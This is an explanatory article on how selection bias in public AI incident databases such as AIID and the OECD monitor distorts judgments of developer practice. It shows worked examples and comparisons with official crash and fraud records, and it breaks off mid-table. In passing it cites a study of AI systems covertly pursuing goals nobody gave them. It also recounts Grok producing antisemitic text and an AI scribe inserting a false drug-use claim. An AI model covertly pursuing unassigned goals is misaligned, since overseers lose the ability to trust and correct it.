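# Selection bias in public AI incident databases as evidence about developer practice

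## What do public AI incident databases contain, and why are they used to judge developers?

A public AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators file accidents and close calls in a shared archive so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* links this practice to an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI lacks a comparable reporting system, and the people who maintain its incident databases work mostly from news stories.

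The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) stand out among public AI incident databases for their size and use. Researchers, journalists and governments cite the number of entries in them as a sign of how dangerous AI is becoming and how carefully companies build it. Judgments based on these counts are subject to selection bias, the error that arises because recorded events differ systematically from unrecorded ones. A database can hold thousands of accurate records and still give a false picture of the companies in it if some kinds of event are much more likely to be recorded than others.

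### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who launched the database, is the organisation's executive director. The database's *About* page lists him and Daniel Atherton as the two incident editors.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part and which harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether the claims are true. The system need not be the main cause, as long as the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Malicious use also counts, so a fraud with a cloned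 voice qualifies even if the voice software worked as its maker intended.

An entry begins when someone submits a source, usually a news article. The editors call each source a report and give the underlying event an incident number, which can have any number of reports attached. Before creating a number, an editor searches for an existing entry on the same event and checks that there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, dates the event, and fills in fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved.

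The developer is whoever built the system, and the deployer is whoever put it to use. In an entry from September 2026, an AI scribe (software that writes up medical appointments) added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record. The medical practice is the deployer and the scribe's maker is the developer. When no source names the developer, editors must not guess one from market share or how the output looks. They can attach later responses to an entry, such as a recall or a fine, but no core field records what the developer did beforehand to prevent the event.

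Submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID) come from a small group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. It also reports, citing AIID, that most contributors submit what they happen to read. The AIID leaderboard credits one editor, Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93 new incidents. AIID's contents therefore depend heavily on what Atherton has had time to look for.

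In September 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that the database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents around May 2026. By late September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) was numbered 1697, but this is not the total number of incidents, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

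The incident numbers also do not follow the order of events. Incident 1690, also on the front page that month, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local television station reported in October 2022. Atherton (2026) explains that the 148 incident numbers added from May to July 2026 cover both recent events and older ones found in backlogs and systematic searches, including a concentrated set from Kosovo.

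### The OECD monitor and two smaller trackers

AIM does by machine most of what AIID's editors do by hand. An expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

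- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

AIM takes its articles from Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. It selects clusters tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events based on a summary. The same models then classify the full text of each article, and the cluster takes the most common label. A cluster first labelled an incident therefore becomes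 a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and fields such as harm type, severity, affected stakeholders and country. Finally, AIM compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones it already holds and merges those that o3-mini classifies as the same event.

This pipeline runs daily and attaches articles to an event for four days, so later coverage may be recorded as a separate incident. The OECD says in one passage that about 1,000 clusters a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, and in another that they yield an average of 30. It does not independently verify the news stories. It has used the present method only since November 2024, and staff are still reprocessing older entries, which came from earlier classification software. Mengesha and colleagues found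 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, and 1,460 incidents in AIID at about the same time.

Two smaller projects often appear beside these. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes public submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository defines an incident broadly enough to include events that only potentially cause harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from AIID and uses a language model to grade their severity across ten categories of harm, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence. MIT warns that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias in the tracker's results.

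### Near misses, hazards and security lapses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but was caught or happened to do none. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. AIID's editors, Atherton and McGregor, do too, but only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, so AIID will usually have no entry when a built-in safeguard works as designed.

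Hazards are a broader category that includes near misses and situations in which nothing has yet gone wrong, such as a newly found vulnerability. The nearest equivalent in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is the "issue", which its editors keep separate from incidents. These distinctions are hard to make in practice. In an early AIID coding of 100 incidents, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

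A security lapse is a failure to keep a model, its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its test environment or company data within intended limits. It may be an incident, a near miss or neither. For example, if an AI company exposes employee data through faulty access controls, the event falls outside AIID's scope because no AI system caused the exposure.

### How the counts came to stand for safety

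The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the best-known publication to use these figures. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. For AIM, the chapter reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. It also notes that AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, and that the totals for past years keep changing.

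The summary of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is less careful. One of its headline findings is that responsible AI is falling behind AI capability, "with safety benchmarks lagging and incidents rising sharply". This treats the incident count as evidence of how responsibly the industry works. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported the same figures to security professionals, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) is a public chart of figures from an earlier edition.

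Governments are part of the intended audience. When the OECD launched AIM, it promised real-time evidence for policy and regulatory decisions, but conceded that media-reported incidents are "only the tip of the iceberg". The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This is more modest than estimating total harm, but a policymaker could easily take a growing share of coverage for a growing risk.

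The AI Incident Database's early coding also counts incidents by the company responsible for the system involved, with Google at 19, Amazon at 7, Tesla at 5, and Facebook and Apple at 4 each. These counts, like rankings of AI products by number of entries, are easily read as safety rankings. Atherton and McGregor advise against this because a high count may reflect a broad range of products or a later clean-up of the tags. They ask researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

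People still use incident counts largely because they have little other evidence. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the safety and responsible AI benchmarks. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. AIID and AIM are free, cover many companies, and do not depend on developers being willing to publish.

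### From an outcome to a practice

Developer practice means what a company that builds AI systems does to prevent failures through design and testing before release, detect the failures that still occur, contain the damage, and disclose the failures to users, regulators or the public. A company can be good at one of these and poor at another.

An entry records an outcome, from which a reader has to infer the developer's practice. The Grok episode of July 2025, which Stanford HAI recounts, is a very favourable case for making that inference. An update relaxed the safety filters of Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X. Shortly afterwards, Grok responded to user prompts with antisemitic text and praise for Hitler. Screenshots spread within hours. xAI removed the content, suspended Grok's text replies for a time and issued a statement.

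The account gives at least an outline of containment and disclosure. Detection is less clear, because the public learned of the problem from users and cannot tell whether xAI's staff had noticed it first. On prevention, the company described a failure of content controls, while critics said that the decision to weaken the filters had made the harm predictable. The account does not show what tests xAI ran before the update, which is the information a reader would most want.

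Many entries give much less detail. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about fraudsters using deepfake videos of him to deceive his fans. The harm is clear, but Stanford HAI doesn't name the tool's developer, so readers can't assess any company's practice.

### What a count is made of

Adding entries together does not remove this gap, and it brings in a further problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

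**expected count = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The inclusion probability is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the database.

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a year with a chatbot, 2 in every 100,000 end in harm, and 5% of the harmful ones reach a database. The expected count is 10 incidents a year. Each row below the starting year doubles one factor and keeps the other two the same.

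| | Conversations | Harmful events per 100,000 | Harmful events | Share recorded | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles | 10 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Recording doubles | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these histories apart. Twice as many people come to harm when use doubles, but each conversation is as safe as before, and nothing changes for users when only recording doubles. The product has become more dangerous only if the harm rate doubles. Even then, the developer may not be the cause, since deployers and attackers also affect how often a system does harm.

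Small counts can vary widely by chance. If harmful events occur independently, a chatbot with an expected count of 10 entries a year will have between 4 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20, even if none of the three factors changes.

Better prevention lowers a developer's harm rate, but better detection and franker disclosure raise the probability that its failures enter the database. A company that starts looking harder for its own failures and publishing them can therefore raise its count while its product stays as safe as before. If a developer halved its harm rate and doubled the share of failures that became public, its count would not change.

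The OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* reports that the number of incidents in AIM is rising but that their share of all AI-related news events is stable. On AIM's front page, the OECD says that the share has fallen. Growing press interest in AI or growing use of it could each produce this pattern alone, so the comparison does not show which is responsible.

If every harmful event had the same 5% chance of being recorded, a database with enough entries would still allow roughly correct comparisons between kinds of harm, or between companies. Selection bias arises because the chances differ. If 10 fatal crashes each have a 90% chance of being recorded, and 10,000 wrongful loan refusals each have a 0.1% chance, the expected counts are 9 and 10. The two problems would appear about equally common in the database, although the loan refusals are a thousand times more frequent.

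Epidemiologists face this difficulty when they count disease. They distinguish passive surveillance, which counts the cases that others choose to report, from active surveillance, which looks for cases by a fixed procedure in a defined population. AIID is passive. AIM is also passive, even though its software scans the news every day, because it searches journalists' reports rather than the places where people use AI. The false entry in the Australian medical record was recorded as an incident because the patient spoke to a broadcaster. An active system would have sampled appointments at which doctors used an AI scribe and compared each note with what was said, whether or not any patient had complained.

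## How does an event become an entry, and which events drop out?

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from harmful event to database entry as a funnel with six filters. Someone must notice the harm (detection), connect it to an AI system (attribution), write it down (recording) and tell an outsider (disclosure and reporting). An editor or a piece of software must then find the account (capture) and accept it (scope). An event that fails any filter leaves no entry, so its inclusion probability is the chance that it passes all six.

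### The six filters

An AI scribe added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record, and the incident passed all six filters. At each filter, a small change in the circumstances could have stopped it.

Detection fails when nobody can see the harm. If the patient had never looked at the record, the false claim would have stayed there and perhaps changed how the next doctor treated them. Automated screening of job applicants has the same problem, because an applicant the software wrongly ranks low usually gets the same rejection letter as other rejected applicants.

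A patient who does find the false claim may assume that the doctor mistyped. The harm is then visible, but the event drops out at attribution because nobody recognises it as an AI failure. Attribution is easy when the victim was typing into a chatbot, but harder when AI is one component of a larger service. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2024 incident in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. News outlets watch their traffic closely and can publish what they find, whereas a small shop that lost the same share of its visitors might have blamed the economy.

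For an event to be recorded, somebody must create a record of the harm and that record must survive. A doctor who spots the false line while checking the note can delete it, and then nothing may remain to show that the scribe wrote it.

Even a good record leads to an entry only if it reaches someone who will report it. The medical practice could log the error and complain to the scribe's maker, but both would have reasons to keep the matter quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 recorded incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. This suggests that the databases would contain few incidents if they relied on companies to disclose them. The figure does not measure how much companies conceal, because all of these incidents had become public anyway.

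Whether an event becomes an entry depends on which sources a database uses. AIM draws on what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets, so it misses harms that appear only in court rulings or regulators' decisions, although the OECD plans to add both as sources. AIID accepts many kinds of public document, but someone has to submit them. If only a local radio station had covered the scribe, in a language that no contributor follows, probably no one would have submitted the story.

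The last filter is the database's own definition of an incident. A report that blames "a computer error" may not qualify for AIID, whose editors require an identifiable AI system. Definitions also change. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the software that AIM used before November 2024, defines an incident or hazard broadly enough to include unexpected deviations from a system's normal performance. It also treats a simple statistical credit score as AI. AIM's present definition requires one of four kinds of harm, or a plausible path to one. A malfunction that qualified in 2023 could therefore have been excluded in 2025.

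### Which events get through

Mengesha and colleagues sort events into three classes by how likely they are to reach a database. The events most likely to be included are sudden, dramatic and new, and clearly involve AI. They harm individual consumers who speak English and have the means to make themselves heard, often in a regulated sector or a fashionable field. One example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Another is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

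Events with a moderate probability of becoming an entry can be detected and leave a record, but face obstacles to attribution or disclosure. They include cases of algorithmic bias that victims take to court, incidents that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons.

The low class consists of slow, diffuse harms that are hard to trace to a cause and fall on poor or remote populations. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, and no journalist takes up the story. The lender eventually replaces the system, and nobody identifies the pattern.

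These classes are judgments with no measured rates behind them. They also describe events, and a single AI product can cause events in more than one class. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an event from the AIAAIC Repository in which an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. If a guard had looked at the image first and waved the student through, the detector would have made the same error, but the public would probably never have heard of it. Anyone judging how well the developer built the detector would need to count both kinds of event.

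### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues hold that the biases at different stages multiply. They give no numbers for the filters, so the numbers in the table below are invented. The table follows a harm to a consumer, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and a near miss inside an AI company, such as an AI agent that starts deleting the wrong files before an engineer stops it. Each probability applies to the events that passed all the filters above it, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the filters influence one another.

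| Filter | Consumer harm: chance of passing | Left of 100 | Internal near miss: chance of passing | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 90 | 0.60 | 600 |
| Attribution | 0.80 | 72 | 0.90 | 540 |
| Recording | 0.90 | 65 | 0.80 | 432 |
| Disclosure | 0.60 | 39 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Capture | 0.70 | 27 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 26 | 0.80 | 5 |

A consumer harm has about a 26% chance of entering the database, and a near miss has about a 0.5% chance. Near misses are ten times as common in this example, yet the database ends up with about five consumer harms for every near miss.

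Most of the distortion comes from disclosure. A consumer harm is 30 times as likely as a near miss to pass that filter, while the other five filters together make less than a twofold difference. But even if no single filter had such a large effect, small differences would compound over six steps. If one kind of harm had a 90% chance of passing each filter and another had an 80% chance, 53% of events of the first kind would reach the database, compared with only 26% of the second.

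Some near misses do enter the databases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a reported case from February 2026 in which an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. This happened in a clinical setting, where people who did not work for the developer could see it. An engineer who stops a test inside an AI company may be the only witness, and is accountable to that company.

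### What newsrooms choose to cover

Most events reach AIID and AIM through news stories, so journalists' sense of what readers want affects both which events become public and which the databases record. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue goals nobody gave them, argues that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel or emotive, that centre on a human story, or that cause serious measurable harm such as a death. If so, technical failures without a victim are unlikely to appear. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from what makes news, not from a comparison of incidents that reporters covered with ones they ignored.

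In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, published on AIID's blog, three business students at George Washington University studied how the subject matter of the coverage has changed (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024). They used the language model BERT to turn the reports in AIID into lists of numbers, so that reports with similar content lay close together. They then used software to assign topics and find clusters, and drew the result as a flat map.

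The few reports from 2015 and 2016 dealt mainly with racist and sexist results from search algorithms, though robots and self-driving cars were also prominent. After 2018, coverage of robots fell sharply while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019 the focus had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about chatbots, deepfakes and image generators increased greatly in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

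Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' attention. Their method can't establish this, since a fall in robot accidents would look the same on the map. The analysis also wasn't peer reviewed, and it used only the journalism that AIID's contributors happened to submit. It is still a useful warning about trends. If reporters stop covering a type of failure, the number of recorded incidents will fall whether or not developers have fixed anything.

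The OECD's paper on trends in media-reported incidents finds something similar in AIM. Across its 14 themes, which include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, it identifies three patterns in the share of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. Because shares must add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even as its coverage grows. If privacy accounts for 30 of 100 stories in one year and 45 of 300 in the next, its share halves from 30% to 15%, although the number of stories about it rises by half. A theme's share may therefore decline because harm is falling, because journalists have lost interest, or because coverage of deepfakes has grown faster.

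Selection also affects which harms appear within a single theme. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The most common harm to the individual child was sexualisation (316 incidents), followed by sexual exploitation (131), while addiction or compulsive use had 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, because dependence and persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. For example, a teenager's growing attachment to a chatbot has no date, identified victim or police investigation until it ends in a crisis, whereas a fake nude image circulating around a school has a date, a victim and often an investigation.

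*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of incidents with the growth in AI use, identifies two ways that news selection may bias AIID's count over time, in opposite directions. When the public becomes more interested in AI, reporters cover more of its failures, and the count rises along with use. As AI becomes routine, however, each failure attracts less coverage. For example, the first robotaxi to block a fire engine may make national news, but the fiftieth may not even be reported locally. The authors suspect that the second effect is by far the stronger, but they have not measured it.

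### Whose news reaches the databases

These databases rely largely on the American and British press. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined AIID and AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024. The Guardian was AIID's largest source, with 143 reports, followed by The Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC, with 53 to 95 each. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents concerned the United States alone.

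Some of this imbalance is probably real, because many AI products come from American companies and reach American users first. Differences between other countries are harder to explain this way. AIAAIC had 59 incidents for the United Kingdom and 21 for India, which has about twenty times as many people. AIM began with a similar skew. The OECD's note on the older software describes a feed of more than 150,000 English-language articles a day.

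Few people submit incidents to AIID, which adds to the effect. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that the seven largest submitters, counting all anonymous submissions as one, accounted for over 70% of its incidents. Four named people had supplied about half. Atherton was the largest single contributor, with 149 of 657 incidents, or 23%, and his share has since risen to more than half. Some contributors search systematically, with keyword alerts and machine translation, but most do not.

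AIID added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026, and the mix of incidents reflects a search in a new region. Atherton spent part of that time searching news outlets and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed. The largest category in the batch, with 22 entries, was fraud with synthetic media, such as deepfake endorsements of medical products. Nine of the 22 come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without them the category would have had 13 entries and might not have been the largest.

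The searches made AIID a better record of fraud in the region and showed that the earlier lack of such entries meant little. A reader in 2025 who found few deepfake scams from Croatia in AIID could have concluded that they were rare there, when nobody had searched the Croatian press. Other languages and regions may have similar gaps today.

### Old events and uncertain dates

Late additions also distort comparisons between years. The batch from early 2026 includes a Croatian scam from 2023 that used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić, and a sinus operation from 2022 in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance and the patient suffered a stroke. A count by date of addition places both events in 2026. If entries are counted by event date instead, the totals for 2022 and 2023 rise years later, and the most recent months always look too low because many of their incidents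 haven't been added yet. Statisticians can adjust for a delay that follows a regular pattern, but this one is irregular because the backlog search depends on when an editor has time.

Gaps in data collection can look like changes in how often incidents occur. Chen and colleagues note that AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not because incidents had declined. Unless editors have since filled that gap, a chart that starts in 2022 will exaggerate the rise that follows.

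Many events have no clear date. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found no recorded date on which the harm began, so they used the date under which the database listed the event. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID's editors discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a difficult case. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's faulty components came into use, or when the harm could be said to have ended for families whose children went into foster care.

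### One event with many entries, and many events with one

An editor could also count the Dutch scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately. AIID generally gives harms that are spread across society a single entry. Its editors have also proposed a category of "variants" for events in which the same system harms different people in much the same way. These are sensible ways to keep an archive readable, but they make its counts a poor measure of how often a product fails. A company whose chatbot fails ten thousand times in the same way could receive one entry, fewer than a company whose chatbot fails once in each of ten different ways.

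AIM is more likely to split one event into several, because it stops adding articles to an event after four days. News about a serious harm often continues much longer. A death may be followed by a first report, a lawsuit months later, a settlement, and then a long article on what went wrong. AIM's duplicate check may fail to link these stories, because it covers only the ten most similar summaries, and the summary of a settlement may resemble summaries of other settlements more than the summary of the death.

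AIM's software also picks up composite stories, which describe a pattern or give a general warning rather than report a particular event. For example, an article about the dangers of AI companions for teenagers may mention several deaths that AIM already lists, and AIM may then count the article as a separate incident.

Allmendinger and colleagues pooled AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, removed AIM records in which no harm had occurred or no AI system had contributed to it, and merged duplicates, counting later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, fewer than the 9,218 that AIM alone had listed in May. The difference is not a duplication rate, because their figures do not separate duplicates from records removed for other reasons.

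Classification errors affect the older material too. The OECD tested the software that AIM used before November 2024 on 339 examples. The software found 90% of the real incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were real. These figures are a poor guide to daily use, because nearly three quarters of the test examples were real incidents, against perhaps 1–3% of the AI stories in today's feed. False alarms could have been far more common in daily use, though the non-incidents in the test were deliberately hard to tell apart from real ones. When the software had to assign a type of harm, it scored only 57%, so any breakdown of the older entries by harm type is doubtful until the OECD has reprocessed them.

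A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows over-counting and under-counting in the same data. They wanted to count the conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most of these were reports of actual self-harm, reports of the resulting lawsuits, or composite stories. After they removed the composites and merged the duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw entries rose almost tenfold, but there were too few distinct cases to support any trend.

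AIID had two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were composites, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A language model that read the twelve entries estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composites. A raw count of entries gives each of those two composites the same weight as an entry about one person's death.

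Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025. They relied on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and assumed that other chatbots behave similarly, so the true number could be quite different. Even so, their estimate is far larger than any count in the databases. Most of these conversations presumably ended without physical injury, and reporters had no way to learn of them.

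Because so much goes unreported, Mengesha and colleagues consider even a database with duplicates a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is convincing for common and private harms like these conversations, but less so for rare events that reporters follow closely, such as deaths involving self-driving cars. If the press covers nearly every death and reports on it again at each court hearing, AIM could end up with more entries than there were deaths.

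## How do the databases compare with fuller records of the same harms?

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which governments require companies to report harm, so researchers can check a news-based database against a fuller record. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents month by month and found almost no relationship between the two. Sean McGregor, who launched AIID, co-wrote the paper.

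### Self-driving collisions in California

The comparison starts in January 2019. From then on, AIID listed 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The researchers used 793 DMV reports and 75 AIID incidents, some of which date back to 2014.

If press coverage followed collisions, months with many DMV reports would also tend to have many AIID incidents. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.123 between the two monthly counts, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.123 shows that one series accounts for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other. Because the press may take time to report a crash, the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, 0.199, came with a two-month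 delay, but unrelated series could easily produce a correlation of that size by chance.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a harm that persists at a steady level, with or without effective controls. A fixed rule assigns the phase based on how far the month's count is from that source's average and whether counts have been rising over three months.

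The two sources showed the same phase in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase appears in each series, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

Finally, the researchers looked for dates when the average level of each series shifted. The DMV series shifted in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. AIID shifted on only two of these dates, February 2021 and November 2024, and also in October 2022, when the DMV series did not. The researchers think the shifts missing from AIID reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

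Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its collisions in the DMV records fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. AIID lists slightly more self-driving incidents for the six months after the suspension than for the six months before, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. The increase is too small to rule out chance, and it covers all companies, whereas the fall in collisions is for Cruise alone. The case still illustrates how the two records can diverge, because a single bad crash can take a fleet off the road and lead to months of news coverage.

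### Weaknesses in the California comparison

The two sources count different things. A low-speed scrape goes to the DMV, but AIID usually has an entry only if the event made the news. AIID's category also extends beyond self-driving collisions to include cases involving Teslas whose drivers were supervising the software, allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its software could do, and a few events outside California. None of these could match a California report. Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla cases when they later read the AIID reports by hand, but they don't say they did so for the statistical comparison.

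AIID's numbers are also so small that even an unbiased sample would match the DMV record poorly. Suppose that California has 10 collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25), and that each collision has the same 8% chance of entering AIID. AIID would then gain 0.8 incidents a month, about its actual rate from late 2020 to late 2024. The expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be:

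**√[0.08 × 25 / (0.08 × 25 + 0.92 × 10)] ≈ 0.42**

The correlation of 0.123 should therefore be compared with about 0.4, not 1. With 74 months of data, it is compatible with true values between about −0.11 and 0.34. That whole range is below 0.4, so AIID does not look like a random sample of collisions.

The low agreement on phases has a similar explanation. AIID had no self-driving incident in 46 of the 85 months counted, and the rule automatically labels such months "no evidenced occurrence", a label the DMV series never receives. The two sources could therefore agree in at most 39 months (46%), which limits kappa to about 0.40. They agreed in 13 of those 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

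The shifts in average level also suggest a weak link between AIID and the DMV records. If AIID's three dates had fallen at random, two or more would have matched DMV dates only about 1% of the time. The researchers write that AIID carries "essentially no information" about the DMV phase, which slightly overstates their results.

The paper also contains errors. It gives the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but those dates span 74. An 85-month comparison would run to January 2026, eleven months after the AIID series ends. If the software filled those months with zeros, some of AIID's empty months are not evidence about press coverage. The paper also gives the DMV's monthly collision count as 0–22, but elsewhere says there was at least one collision every month. It dates the Cruise dragging to October 2023 in one passage and January 2023 in another, and a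 nine-month error matters in a monthly comparison. These errors make the exact figures unreliable, but they are unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship.

A rise in AIID's monthly self-driving entries is therefore poor evidence that collisions rose. AIID's yearly totals or its entries on serious crashes might match the fuller records better, but the study did not test either.

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can still learn from the text of the entries. By reading the reports, they identified Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion there by June 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. They say that two of these events correspond to important shifts in the DMV data, but the nearest shifts in that data came in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is loose. They had also analysed the DMV record beforehand, so this was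 not a blind test. Still, it shows that the entries contain useful information about where companies operate that a monthly count leaves out.

### Crash, fraud and arrest records

AIID also contains far fewer collisions than federal crash data. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes that caused certain kinds of damage or injury if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. AIID had 39 self-driving incidents in the four years to November 2024, or about ten a year. The federal total is a little too high, because two companies may report the same crash and an update can appear as a new report.

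For three other harms, they used a language model to find matching entries in AIID and looked for other records. The table gives the earlier period first.

| Harm | Periods | AIID entries | Other record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams against US residents | 2024, 2025 | 13, 21 | About 48,000 and 73,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI |
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Years to October 2024 and October 2025 | 1, 2 | 117 and 50 breaches at large financial firms, in data from the telecoms company Verizon |
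| Wrongful US arrests after a facial-recognition error | 2022, 2024 | 6, 6 | 2 and 2 cases documented by the American Civil Liberties Union |

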